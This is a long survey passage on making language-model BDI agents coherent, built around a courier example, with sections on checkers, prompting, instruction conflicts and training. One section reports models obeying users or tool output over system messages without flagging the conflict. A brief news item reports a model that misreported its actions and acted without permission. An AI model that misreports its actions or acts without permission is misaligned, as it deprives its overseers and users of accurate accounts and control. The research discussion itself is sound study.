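A state either satisfies a coherence postulate or fails it, but the philosopher Paul Thagard treats coherence as a matter of degree. In *A Coherence-Driven approach to Action Selection*, Joseph, Sierra and Schorlemmer adapt his theory to BDI agents because they want an agent to choose its beliefs, desires and intentions together. They object to the usual order of deliberation, in which an agent picks a goal and may discover only later that it conflicts with something else.

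Each belief, desire or intention is a node in a network. A link between two nodes has a positive weight if they support each other and a negative weight if they conflict. The agent divides the nodes into an accepted set and a rejected set. A division satisfies a positive link if both nodes are in the same set, and a negative link if they are in different sets. The strength of a division is the total weight of the links it satisfies, ignoring minus signs, divided by the number of links. The agent looks for the strongest division and acts on the accepted set.

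Suppose the courier has four nodes: its goal of delivering on time, its belief that the bridge is closed, a plan to cross the bridge and a plan to take the ferry. The bridge is faster, so it supports the goal a little more than the ferry does. The courier's goal is not in question, so it holds that node in the accepted set and compares the ways of dividing the other three. The two best are these:

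| Link | Weight | Keep the belief, take the ferry | Reject the belief, cross the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed bridge and bridge plan | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Goal and bridge plan | +0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Goal and ferry plan | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bridge plan and ferry plan | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | | 2.3 | 2.4 |

The courier maximises coherence by deciding that the bridge is open and driving to it. The link between the belief that the bridge is closed and the plan to cross it only requires the courier to accept one and reject the other, so rejecting either satisfies it. The choice then depends on which plan supports the goal better, and if crossing the bridge does, the courier rejects the belief along with the ferry plan. This is wishful thinking, and the method recommends it whenever the weights give the bridge plan more support for the goal than the ferry plan.

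Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may discard beliefs that contradict a decision they have made. They compare this to cognitive dissonance, the psychological theory that people adjust their beliefs to justify what they have done. They expect the most fundamental beliefs to survive, since these have many supporting links to other nodes. But a belief that has just arrived in a message has few links, however accurate it is, so the belief that should change the courier's plan is the easiest one for it to reject.

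Thagard's theory includes a principle that some propositions are acceptable on their own. Joseph and colleagues use this principle only to choose among divisions that tie for the highest strength. They need a tie-breaker because swapping the accepted and rejected sets never changes a division's strength. The tie-breaker would not help the courier, because the strengths there are 2.4 and 2.3, which are not tied.

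One could instead give the evidence its own node. Suppose the courier adds a node for the dispatcher's message, always accepts it, and links it with a weight of 0.2 to the belief that the bridge is closed. Keeping the belief and taking the ferry now scores 2.5, more than the 2.4 for rejecting the belief and crossing. But suppose the next parcel is more urgent, and the link between the goal and the bridge plan rises to 0.9. Rejecting the belief and crossing then scores 2.7, and the courier again decides that the bridge is open. Its evidence about the bridge has not changed, so the parcel's urgency should not affect whether it believes the bridge is closed.

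A better solution is to settle the beliefs first, using only the evidence, and then hold them fixed while choosing plans. With the closed bridge in the accepted set, the best division uses the ferry, at 2.3. Under Grant and colleagues' postulates, an agent that learns something new also revises its beliefs first, without consulting its desires. The courier can still be wrong about the bridge if the message is wrong, but being in a hurry will no longer change its belief.

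Joseph and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that can either move, which earns points, or plug in to recharge. The robot moves while its need for energy is between 0 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and plugs in once the need reaches 0.6. Coherence only partly explains this sensible behaviour. When the battery is empty, the accepted set contains every node, including the intentions to plug in and to move. The robot plugs in only because that intention has a grade of 0.95 and the intention to move has a grade of 0. Joseph and colleagues left representing plans to future work.

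### Models propose, programs check

A checker that only rejects plans cannot help an agent that has none, such as a courier whose library lacks an entry for the tunnel. In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the missing plan for an AgentSpeak(L) agent. When no plan applies to a goal, a procedure prompts the model with the agent's goals, beliefs and available actions. The model returns plans in a fixed format, and an ordinary program reads them and adds them to the library. The model may introduce new goals and beliefs but must use only the agent's existing actions. Since a reply can take many seconds, Ciatto and colleagues recommend that the agent suspend only the intention that needs the plan and carry on with the others.

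They tested the procedure on an agent that had to reach an object called "home" on a grid with obstacles. A good solution needs only three plans. If home is here, the agent does nothing. If it can perceive home in a neighbouring cell, it moves there. Otherwise, it picks a free direction at random, moves and tries again. Each of four models had five attempts at writing such plans:

| Model | Runs that reached home | General plans per run | Invented beliefs per run | Misused goals or beliefs per run |
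|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 60% | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40% | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

With five runs per model, a single run changes the success rate by 20 points, and developers have since released much stronger models. The more lasting result is that the plans' form poorly predicted whether they worked. Gemini wrote the most plans that could apply to other objects and never misused a goal or belief that the agent already had, but its agent reached home only once. A checker that looked for misused terms would have passed Gemini's plans and flagged some of GPT-4.1's, even though GPT-4.1 succeeded in every run. Ciatto and colleagues left checking the plans at run time to future work.

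An invented belief can do harm without making any plan inconsistent. Suppose a model writes a tunnel plan for the courier with the condition "tunnel traffic light", but nothing in the program ever adds that belief to the store. The plan would be well formed but would never apply.

*A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) gives an argument for checking every step. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 30-step task without an error only about 4% of the time, since 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04. Suppose a checker catches nine errors in ten, never rejects a correct step, and lets the model retry once after each error it catches. Each step then succeeds with a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.981, and the whole task with a probability of about 56%. This calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first,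 but an error caused by misinterpreting the step may well recur.

Their own system runs Qwen3-8B, a small language model, inside a BDI loop. The model extracts beliefs and a goal from a question, writes a plan, and gives each step a condition that should be true once the step is done. When the model marks a step as finished, the surrounding program checks the condition. About 90% of the conditions have the form "belief X is known", so the program only has to look for X in the belief store. It translates some of the others into Prolog, a logic programming language, and passes the rest to a language model.

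Lawton and colleagues ran this agent on 53 of the easiest questions from GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools. It answered five correctly, or 9.4%, whether it started with an empty plan library or with 52 plans from earlier runs. With up to three attempts per question, it answered seven correctly. People score about 95% on these questions, and early agents based on GPT-4 scored about 30%. Lawton and colleagues attribute most of the failures to unreliable web searches and poor choice of tools. They did not run the same model without the loop, so it is unclear whether the loop helped. They also have not yet built the component that will check consistency before the agent commits to an intention.

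Their failures show that a simple check can cover very little. One question asks how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon at his record pace. Without a library, the agent searched for the speed of light instead of his pace and answered 0.00036 hours, when the expected answer was 17 thousand hours. Any speed stored as the denominator satisfies the condition "the denominator is known", so the condition doesn't catch this mistake. The check can also fail a correct step if the model stores the right value under an unexpected name.

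Stronger checkers have had better results on narrower problems. Lawton and colleagues cite two examples. In Logic-LM, a language model translates a problem into symbols and a solver does the reasoning, which improved results on logic tests by 39.2% over a language model alone. Explanation-Refiner uses a theorem prover to find faults in GPT-4's explanations and has the model correct them, which raised the share of valid explanations from 36% to 84%. Both systems handle problems with a clear logical form, which tasks such as searching for someone's marathon pace have less often.

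Nowaczyk argues for such hybrids in general. Language models may suggest beliefs and draft plans, but the architecture must adopt, monitor and revise them by explicit rules. An adoption filter decides whether a proposal becomes an intention, an execution monitor tests whether circumstances still support it, and a reconsideration policy determines when the agent plans again. For the courier, the filter would reject a route over the closed bridge, and the policy would prevent replanning at every junction. The monitor would catch a tunnel that closed during the journey, which a single check before departure would miss. Nowaczyk supports the design with a worked illustration, not an experiment.

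### What the checker needs in order to work

The rules in a checker have no more effect by themselves than Carroll's hypotheticals. If someone offered axiom A2 to the Tortoise, it would accept the axiom and have Achilles write it in the notebook with the others. The checker avoids the regress only because its code runs and blocks the action, so this view also relies on a built-in mechanism, though one outside the reasoner. The code has to run at the right time and check every plan before the van acts on it. If the language model can send commands straight to the steering, or the checker approved the route at 16:00 and the bridge closed at 16:10, the van can drive to the bridge despite the rule. To keep the model from bypassing the checks, Nowaczyk proposes giving the agent only tools with narrow permissions.

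A checker also doesn't change the reasoner. If the courier's language model keeps proposing routes over the closed bridge, the checker will keep rejecting them, and the van will stay parked. The parcel will then be late, even though the courier never acts against the list of closed roads.

Someone must also translate the agent's beliefs and plans into the checker's language, and this is easy to get wrong. Grant and colleagues, for example, record the result of the traveller's flight as "if he is at the airport, he is in London", and he believes that he is not at the airport. In classical logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. His beliefs therefore already entail the result of the flight, so under A4 he may not intend it. Grant and colleagues present his plan as rational, but a checker that applied their axioms literally would reject it. Attaching times to the statements would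 solve this, because he believes only that he isn't at the airport yet, but their model leaves time out.

A language model can do some of the translating. Lawton and colleagues' NatBDI system stores its beliefs and the conditions of its plans as ordinary sentences, and uses a model to judge whether the beliefs imply a condition. Such a model could connect "Crossing 4 shut until 18:00" with the bridge if its input identified Crossing 4 as the bridge. But the check would then be only as reliable as the model's judgement, and the separate checker was partly meant to avoid relying on that judgement.

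Finally, a complete check can take too long. Grant and colleagues prove that deciding whether a better set of intentions exists is NP-complete. This means a computer can quickly verify a proposed better set, but no known method quickly finds one in every case. An agent with 30 recipes has more than a billion sets to consider. Dividing a network of attitudes to maximise coherence is also NP-complete, and Joseph and colleagues use an approximation. Grant and colleagues also assume that each belief revision takes one unit of time, although testing a large set of beliefs for consistency can be very slow.

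Searching only among sets of intentions close to the old one would be quicker, but it can miss the best set. Grant and colleagues give an example with two possible actions where, depending on how a single belief changes, it is best to perform neither, only the first, only the second, or both.

Narrower checks take much less computation. To test a route against a list of closed roads, the courier looks up each road once, so it can repeat the test before every turn. This enforces A2 for roads but does not address A5. The courier will not set out for a bridge listed as closed, but it may queue for the tunnel when the ferry would have been quicker.

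## The view that instructions in plain language are enough

A programmer can give a language model agent that works as a courier one plain instruction: "Before you set off, check your route against everything you believe about it." If the courier's van is 3.2 metres high and the route goes through a tunnel that only takes vehicles up to 3 metres, a capable model with both heights in its context can compare them, even if nobody foresaw the problem. A checker with only a list of closed roads would miss it. The programmer could add a rule about heights, but floods, ferry strikes and parcels that must stay upright would each need another rule.

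The best argument for relying on instructions is that a language model has already learned to draw many inferences, so an instruction only has to prompt it to draw them at the right moment. An instruction also takes almost no effort to add, and anyone can read or change it. It would work like a friend's reminder to someone who usually does what her goals require.

Developers already write instructions like this. ReflAct, a method for prompting agents, requires the model to write one sentence about its current state in relation to its goal before every action. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instruction's wording for ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent acts by typing commands. The prompt in *EvoBelief* (2026) is closer to the courier's sentence. The model receives a drafted action and a record of the agent's situation, and has to classify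 the action as feasible, blocked or unknown. EvoBelief relies on ordinary code as well as instructions, using the code to determine whether an action's outcome counts as evidence for any of the agent's rules.

### What the sentence changes

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of its context. Let c be the courier's context, I the instruction to check the route, r a route through the low tunnel, and θ the model's weights. Adding I changes the probability of r from p_θ(r | c) to p_θ(r | c, I) but leaves θ unchanged. The instruction therefore makes the low tunnel less likely only if the weights already produce better routes when the context includes I.

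If the two probabilities are equal, the courier is in the Tortoise's position, because the notebook has one more sentence but the courier behaves as before. Adding "Always carry out the checks you are told to carry out" has the same weakness, since it also only lengthens the context.

Unlike the Tortoise, a working language model responds to many instructions, and an instruction can lead it to do more than store a premise. Suppose an instruction leads the courier to write "The tunnel takes vehicles up to 3 metres, and the van is 3.2 metres high" before it names a route. The model then chooses a route with these conflicting heights in its context. But it still has to compare them correctly and pick a route that fits the result, and both steps depend on its weights.

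### How a model learned to apply rules in English

Researchers have hoped to direct programs by telling them things since at least 1959, when John McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker. For decades, they had to translate such advice into a formal language before a program could reason from it. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) tested whether a language model could use rules in English directly. In one problem, the model is given that Bob is big, that big people are rough and that all rough people are green, and has to label "Bob is green" true or false.

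They used RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019, and trained several copies of it on different problems. One copy saw only problems that it could solve by looking for the statement among the given facts. Another also saw problems that required up to three steps of inference. They then tested both copies on new facts and rules:

| Steps of inference needed | Trained on lookup only | Trained on up to three steps |
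|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 57.9% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 10.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 11.2% | 97.6% |

Both copies read the same rules, but only one had learned to apply them. The other, the lookup copy, had learned to call a statement false unless it was among the facts, so it did worse than chance on the harder problems, where most statements were true.

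Even the better copies did not work like a theorem prover. When Clark and colleagues deleted a sentence needed to prove a true statement, the answer changed to "false" only 81% of the time. The copies also depended on familiar wording. When crowdworkers rewrote the facts and rules in freer English, the best copy scored 67%, and it reached 99% only after training on similar rewordings.

Developers no longer have to train a model separately for this kind of task. They train general models on large amounts of text and then on following instructions, and many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Models still learn to apply rules through training, but that ability is now so broad that a model may well be able to apply a new rule without further training.

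### Three kinds of agent

Whether the instruction helps a courier that has set off for the low tunnel depends on why it went wrong. If it cannot compare the heights, as the lookup copy of RoBERTa could not apply a rule, telling it to check will not help. The programmer could tell it that the van does not fit in the tunnel, but then the programmer has drawn the inference for it.

A different courier might answer correctly when asked whether the van fits, but never check this while planning. An instruction can help most in this case, because the courier already has the ability and only needs a prompt to use it.

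Finally, a courier might compare the heights on some trips and not on others. An instruction may make it check more often, but it follows the instruction with the same unreliable process. If it misses one blocked route in ten and the instruction halves that rate, it will still set off down one blocked route in twenty. The instruction might also make it too cautious, so that it starts rejecting tunnels the van would fit through.

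### The car wash question

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked whether someone who wants a clean car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and the question spread widely. According to Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, the user tried four chat assistants, and all four said to walk. Their advice is incoherent much as Nadia's plans are, because it leaves out a necessary means to the user's end. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes such answers to salience bias, in which a prominent detail like the distance outweighs an unstated requirement.

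These models very likely had the information that a car must be at the car wash to be washed there. They seem able to use that information but don't. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment that supports this. It tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 with a short instruction called STAR, which has the model set out the situation, task, action and result. With only this instruction, the model recommended driving in all 100 trials, and every answer mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash.

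The same instruction did much worse inside longer prompts like those a commercial product might use. With one such prompt, the model recommended driving in none of 20 trials, and with another in six. In the second set, seven answers mentioned that the car had to be there, but five of those seven did not recommend driving, the necessary means of getting it there. A program classified the answers by looking for set phrases, so it may have misread some of them. An agent's context usually holds far more than one instruction, so the longer prompts are probably the better guide to how an agent would behave.

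An answer of "drive" is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a model that always recommended driving would get the question right. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore paired each question with one that removes the hidden condition. Someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk. They wrote 100 such pairs, covering many everyday situations, and had people confirm that the small change reversed the right answer. If p_A is how often a model chooses the more demanding option when the condition applies, and p_R is how often it does so when the condition does not, its selectivity is

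S = p_A − p_R

Selectivity is 0 for a model that always answers "drive" and 1 for a perfect model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.82 because it chose the demanding option in almost every case that required it, but also in 18% of cases that did not. The people who judged the questions scored 0.87, but this figure is inflated because Li and colleagues used the same judgements to decide which questions to keep.

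They then added three general instructions, one at a time, to the prompts of four models. The last three columns show how much each instruction changed the model's selectivity:

| Model | Selectivity without instruction | Think step by step | List the necessary conditions | Break the goal into steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.64 | +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
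| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | −0.01 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.04 |

Only DeepSeek R1's gain from breaking the goal into steps is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The instruction "List the necessary conditions" is very close to what the programmer asked of the courier. It did not make GPT-5.4 noticeably better at spotting real conditions, and it made the model apply conditions that did not exist 5 percentage points more often. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was unavailable, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. Li and colleagues tried only one wording of each instruction and made the models choose between two options, so a better-worded instruction might help more.

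Stating the hidden condition did help the models that tended to miss it. Adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised the share of correct answers by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with adding an irrelevant clause of similar length. These models could often use the condition once it was stated. But someone has to know the condition to state it, and a general instruction was appealing because it would cover cases nobody had thought of.

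Another of their experiments suggests why general instructions do so little. In Bratman's theory, an agent uses its beliefs to rule out options that cannot work before it compares the rest. If the need to bring the car ruled out walking, the distance to the car wash would not matter. Li and colleagues varied that distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models and measured how strongly each preferred "walk" to "drive" as its immediate answer. In all seven, the preference for walking fell with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, but started lower. Six preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The models weighed the need for the car against the convenience of walking, when they should have used it to rule out walking.

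### Asking an agent to write down its beliefs

A prompt can also ask a model for something like a BDI agent's stores of beliefs, desires and intentions. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this in a simulated city of four districts. Three agents delivered food, medicine and security, and each had seven turns in which to move or hand over supplies. Each district's health started at 100 and fell when the district ran short of supplies. The agents' score was the average health at the end.

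Some agents had to write a section called "Beliefs on Others", predicting what their colleagues would do. This is a prompted form of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and intend. Some had to write their "Internal Beliefs" about the city. A language model translated these into logic, and a solver checked them for contradictions. If it found one, the agent received an explanation and could try again, up to three times. Kostka and Chudziak compared agents with neither section, each section alone, and both, using five older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

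The added structure did not reliably improve coordination. GPT-4o scored well with or without it. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved when it wrote about both its own beliefs and its colleagues, but remained weak. Llama 3.1 8B did best when it wrote only about its colleagues, and got worse when it also had to write its own beliefs. Kostka and Chudziak report that weaker models often predicted their colleagues' actions wrongly. A plan that fits a wrong prediction can easily send two agents to the wrong districts.

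They did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of writing beliefs down from the effect of the solver, because every agent that wrote down internal beliefs also had the solver. The health of a city is only indirect evidence of whether an agent's plans fit its beliefs. An agent could write a consistent account of its surroundings and still move to the wrong district.

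### When instructions conflict

The courier's instruction to check its route is in the same context as other instructions, such as a customer's message that says "Take the tunnel, I'm in a hurry". Most developers put their own instructions in a system message, which is supposed to outrank what users write. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Control Illusion*. They gave six models 100 writing tasks, each with two incompatible requirements, such as at least ten sentences and fewer than five. They put the requirement that should take priority in the system message and the other in the user's message.

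When a model received only one of the two requirements, it complied between 75% and 91% of the time. When the requirements conflicted, it obeyed only the system message in 10% to 46% of cases on average, depending on the model. The models could follow each instruction on its own, so the failure lay in choosing between them. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, treat the ability to follow an instruction and the choice between conflicting instructions as separate questions for the same reason.

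When Geng and colleagues labelled the two requirements and stated which took priority, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the higher-priority one 78% of the time, up from 20%, and GPT-4o mini 81%, up from 43%. This is good evidence that better wording helps a great deal, though the models still failed about one time in five. Llama 70B pointed out the conflict in a fifth of its answers, but in 38% of those it still obeyed only the lower-priority requirement.

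Newer models still have this problem. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. In one test, five sources, including the operator's policy and the user, each specified a different style for naming data fields. Qwen3-8B followed the style specified in the output of a tool it had called.

The layout of the messages often decided which of two conflicting lines a model followed. When both lines were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the lines were in separate messages, that share was 23% to 63%. The Qwen 3 models followed an operator's policy at the start of the system message in 6% to 17% of its conflicts with later lines. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained to give system messages priority, followed it in 63% and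 76%.

An explicit ranking worked better. Laddha and colleagues numbered the conflicting lines and told the models to follow the one with the lowest number. The largest Qwen 3.5 model did so in 76% of the replies that obeyed either line, and in 95% when it reasoned before answering. But in every model, at most 3% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting lines mentioned the conflict or hedged, so the courier's operator would seldom learn from a reply that the agent had not followed the instruction to check. Most of these instructions were single lines that a language model had written for the test, and models may respond differently to real prompts.

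Researchers can also change which instruction a model follows without changing the prompt. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B usually obeys the user when system and user instructions conflict, and that the numbers it computes while reading the prompt indicate which instruction it will follow. By adjusting those numbers as the model ran, they raised its obedience to the system message from 13% to 53%. They tested this intervention on only one model and four conflicts, but it shows directly that the text alone does not determine an instruction's effect.

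### Not following and not inferring

A courier told "Respect all height limits" may know that the van is too high for the tunnel and drive there anyway, which is a failure to follow the instruction. Or it may never connect the van's height with the limit, which is a failure to infer what the instruction implies. The tests with conflicting requirements mostly measure whether an agent follows instructions, and the car wash question measures whether it infers what they imply.

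A courier that has not realized the van won't fit through the tunnel may only need to be told. One that knows this and still heads for the tunnel needs a clearer statement of which instruction comes first, a checker that can stop the van, or training that changes how it responds to written policies.

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reports that OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests in which the model sometimes failed to disclose its actions accurately and carried out tasks without asking the user's permission. The report does not establish whether the model ignored instructions to ask or failed to infer from its instructions that it should.

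## The view that training can make an agent coherent

A courier agent may know that its van is too tall for a tunnel and drive there anyway. It already has every statement it needs to avoid the mistake. An instruction would give it another statement, whereas training changes its weights, θ.

Carroll's regress does not apply to this kind of change. Achilles could only give the Tortoise statements to accept, whereas a training program changes the model directly. It runs the model on an example, scores the output, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the score, and adjusts the weights. Ryle's pupil, who could recite the rules but not use them, also needed practice rather than more statements. In *Critical Thinking for Language Models*, Betz, Voigt and Richardson (2020) took the idea directly from textbooks on reasoning, according to which students learn by doing many exercises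 and not just by studying theory.

An agent trained to be coherent in some situations may not be coherent in others. Suppose a thousand simulated deliveries teach the courier never to drive to a closed bridge. It may have learned to check every part of a route against its beliefs, or only to avoid bridges when the word "closed" appears nearby. Either habit would get a perfect score in training, but only the first would stop the courier from planning a route that uses a cancelled ferry.

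Betz and colleagues found that training on a narrow set of exercises can help a language model complete arguments unlike those in the exercises. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on artificial arguments about topics such as football fans and shampoo. One set of exercises contained only three forms of argument, including a general version of modus ponens. The model could then complete arguments of other, more complex forms, and arguments about dinosaurs and philosophers, which the exercises never mentioned. But it got no better at the harder tasks of identifying the unstated premise of an everyday argument and answering questions from China's civil service examination.

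### A fact without its consequence

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a much simpler failure, which they called the reversal curse. A model that learns from its training text that A is B often cannot use this to answer a question about B. When asked to name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, GPT-4 was right 79% of the time. Given the parent and asked for the child, it was right 33% of the time.

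The effect is starker when researchers control what the model learns. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, trained Llama 2 7B on sentences such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence". The model then correctly answered 95.3% of questions in the same direction but only 2.2% in the reverse direction. The training had made "Karen Lawrence" more probable after text about Jennifer Lawrence's mother, but nothing in it rewarded making "Jennifer Lawrence" more probable after text about Karen's child.

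Models have little trouble with the same step when the fact is in their context. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues confirmed this in 2025 with a later model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. It still failed to reverse a set of facts after ordinary training on them, but reversed them well when they were in the prompt. Adding reversed statements and other inferences to the training text largely fixed this. A model that reasons before it answers can also sometimes find the answer by listing likely people and recalling each one's mother, but this works only if the right person is on the list.

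The reversal curse matters more for what the courier learned in training than for today's message about the bridge, which is in its context. If developers trained it on "The low crossing is the Mill Tunnel", it might not recall this when a customer mentions the Mill Tunnel. An agent that can draw an inference from text in its context may not draw the same inference from facts it learned in training.

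### Penalising inconsistent beliefs

One response is to train directly on the relations between beliefs. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) does this with a loss, a number that training is designed to reduce. The paper defines a model's degree of belief in a statement as the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true.

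Let X again be "The bridge is closed" and Y "The van must take the tunnel". Suppose the courier's model gives X a probability of p and Y a probability of q. The implication X → Y fails in only one case, when X is true and Y is false. If one treats the two answers as independent, the model gives this case a probability of p(1 − q), and the loss is

L = −ln(1 − p(1 − q))

This is an instance of the semantic loss, which *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) defines for any formula of propositional logic. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, the forbidden case has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the loss is −ln 0.37, or about 0.99. The table compares two ways to reduce it. The last column gives the loss when the developer also requires X to be true, so that only the case in which both statements are true counts as correct:

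| | p (X) | q (Y) | Loss for X → Y | Loss for X → Y with X required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 1.31 |
| Becomes surer of Y | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Becomes less sure of X | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 2.59 |

If the loss covers only the implication, the agent can satisfy it equally well by doubting that the bridge is closed or by concluding that the van must take the tunnel. The loss therefore allows the same freedom as the wide reading of the means-end requirement. Requiring the agent to accept the premise as well removes this freedom, but the developer then has to know that the premise is true. Calanzone and colleagues use this stricter loss where a database of facts shows whether the premise is true.

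They trained Llama 2 7B on facts and implications about a few animals and plants, then tested it on facts it had not seen. The scores run from 0 to 1. "Implication" is how often the model accepted the consequence of a statement it accepted, and "negation" is how often it gave different answers to a statement and its negation:

| Training | Factual accuracy (F1) | Implication | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
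| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Facts only, ordinary loss | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Negation loss | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Implication loss | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Both losses combined | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Training with the implication loss made the model almost perfect at implications but almost incapable of handling negation, and it answered as if the word "not" were missing. Training with the negation loss did similar damage to implications. Only the combined loss improved both, so a developer who leaves a requirement out of the loss may end up with a model that violates that requirement more often than before.

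Some of the improvement carried over to new material. After training on facts about six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, the model's factual accuracy on narrower categories rose from 0.21 to 0.72. Its score on reversed implications, which infer "not X" from "not Y", fell from 0.84 to 0.59. Calanzone and colleagues suspect that their method succeeded partly because the test facts were similar to the training facts. They also warn that training on incorrect rules can make a model less consistent.

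A penalty encourages the network to satisfy the constraints but doesn't guarantee that it will, however small the loss becomes. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) contrasts the semantic loss with a layer that enforces the constraints whenever the network makes a prediction. Even with correct constraints, adding the loss changed average performance by at most 0.02 on the same 0-to-1 scale, although it improved performance by 0.11 to 0.15 on sudoku, one of the most tightly constrained tasks. The survey *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out that training also leaves the constraints hidden in the weights, which makes the network harder to control and interpret.

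These experiments concern beliefs, but a developer could apply the same loss to a belief and a plan. If p is the courier's confidence that the bridge is closed and b is the probability that it plans to cross, the loss −ln(1 − pb) penalises planning to cross while believing the bridge is closed. Training could reduce this loss by making the courier doubt that the bridge is closed, unless the developer holds the belief fixed.

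Developers also train for consistency in a looser sense. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, cite several projects that train models to behave the same way when prompts differ only in an irrelevant detail. They add that such training can reinforce harmful traits as well as beneficial ones. Even a courier that ignored every road closure would be consistent in this sense.

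### Training on a model's own deductions

Akyürek and colleagues wanted a model's training text to bring its consequences with it. Their method, deductive closure training, uses the model's ability to reason about text in its context to write the missing training examples:

1. Start with a statement, either from a trusted source or from the model itself.
2. Have the model write statements that the first one implies and statements that contradict it.
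3. Ask the model how probable each statement is, and find the most probable way of labelling them all true or false that respects the implications and contradictions.
4. Train the model on the statements labelled true.

The third step can reject the statement it started from. Suppose the model gives "Country music originated in the United Kingdom" a probability of 0.6. It gives an implied statement, that the UK is famous for country music, only 0.2, and a contradicting statement, that country music originated in the United States, 0.9. If the first statement is true, the implied one must be true and the contradicting one false, so this labelling scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. The best labelling with the first statement false scores 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. The method therefore labels the first statement false, even though the model gave it a probability of 0.6. This calculation doesn't depend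 on the model's goals, unlike the courier's coherence network, where the urgency of a parcel could determine whether the network accepted that the bridge was closed.

The method raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy at judging factual claims from 71.7% to 83.5% without outside information. Without the third step, accuracy reached 77.5%. One test used pairs of incompatible claims, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The share of pairs in which the model called both claims true fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. On the questions about celebrities' parents, accuracy in the reverse direction rose from 2.2% to 48.3%, but on two other sets of reversed facts it reached only 10.7% and 15.7%.

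Deductive closure training also helped the model answer questions about the consequences of new facts. If a model learns that the UK has a new prime minister, for example, it should change its answer about who is married to the prime minister. After learning ten invented facts through ordinary training, the model answered 0.7% of such questions correctly. The best version of deductive closure training reached 41.7%. With a thousand new facts, the figures were 4.1% and 15.4%.

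Later work has trained models to write better training material for themselves. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, list its implications and train on them. They then rewarded it for lists that helped it answer questions without the passage. It answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, against 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it trained on more passages, it did worse on questions about earlier ones.

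Deductive closure training stores conclusions that a model can already draw, but doesn't teach it to draw them. Similarly, if Achilles had written Z in the notebook himself, the Tortoise would have had Z but would have been no more likely to draw the next conclusion. A statement also has far more consequences than anyone can store, and Akyürek and colleagues went only one step beyond each starting statement. Their method is useful for facts a courier relies on every day, such as the heights of local tunnels, but the courier still has to combine them with this afternoon's messages as it plans.

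### Rewarding the right action

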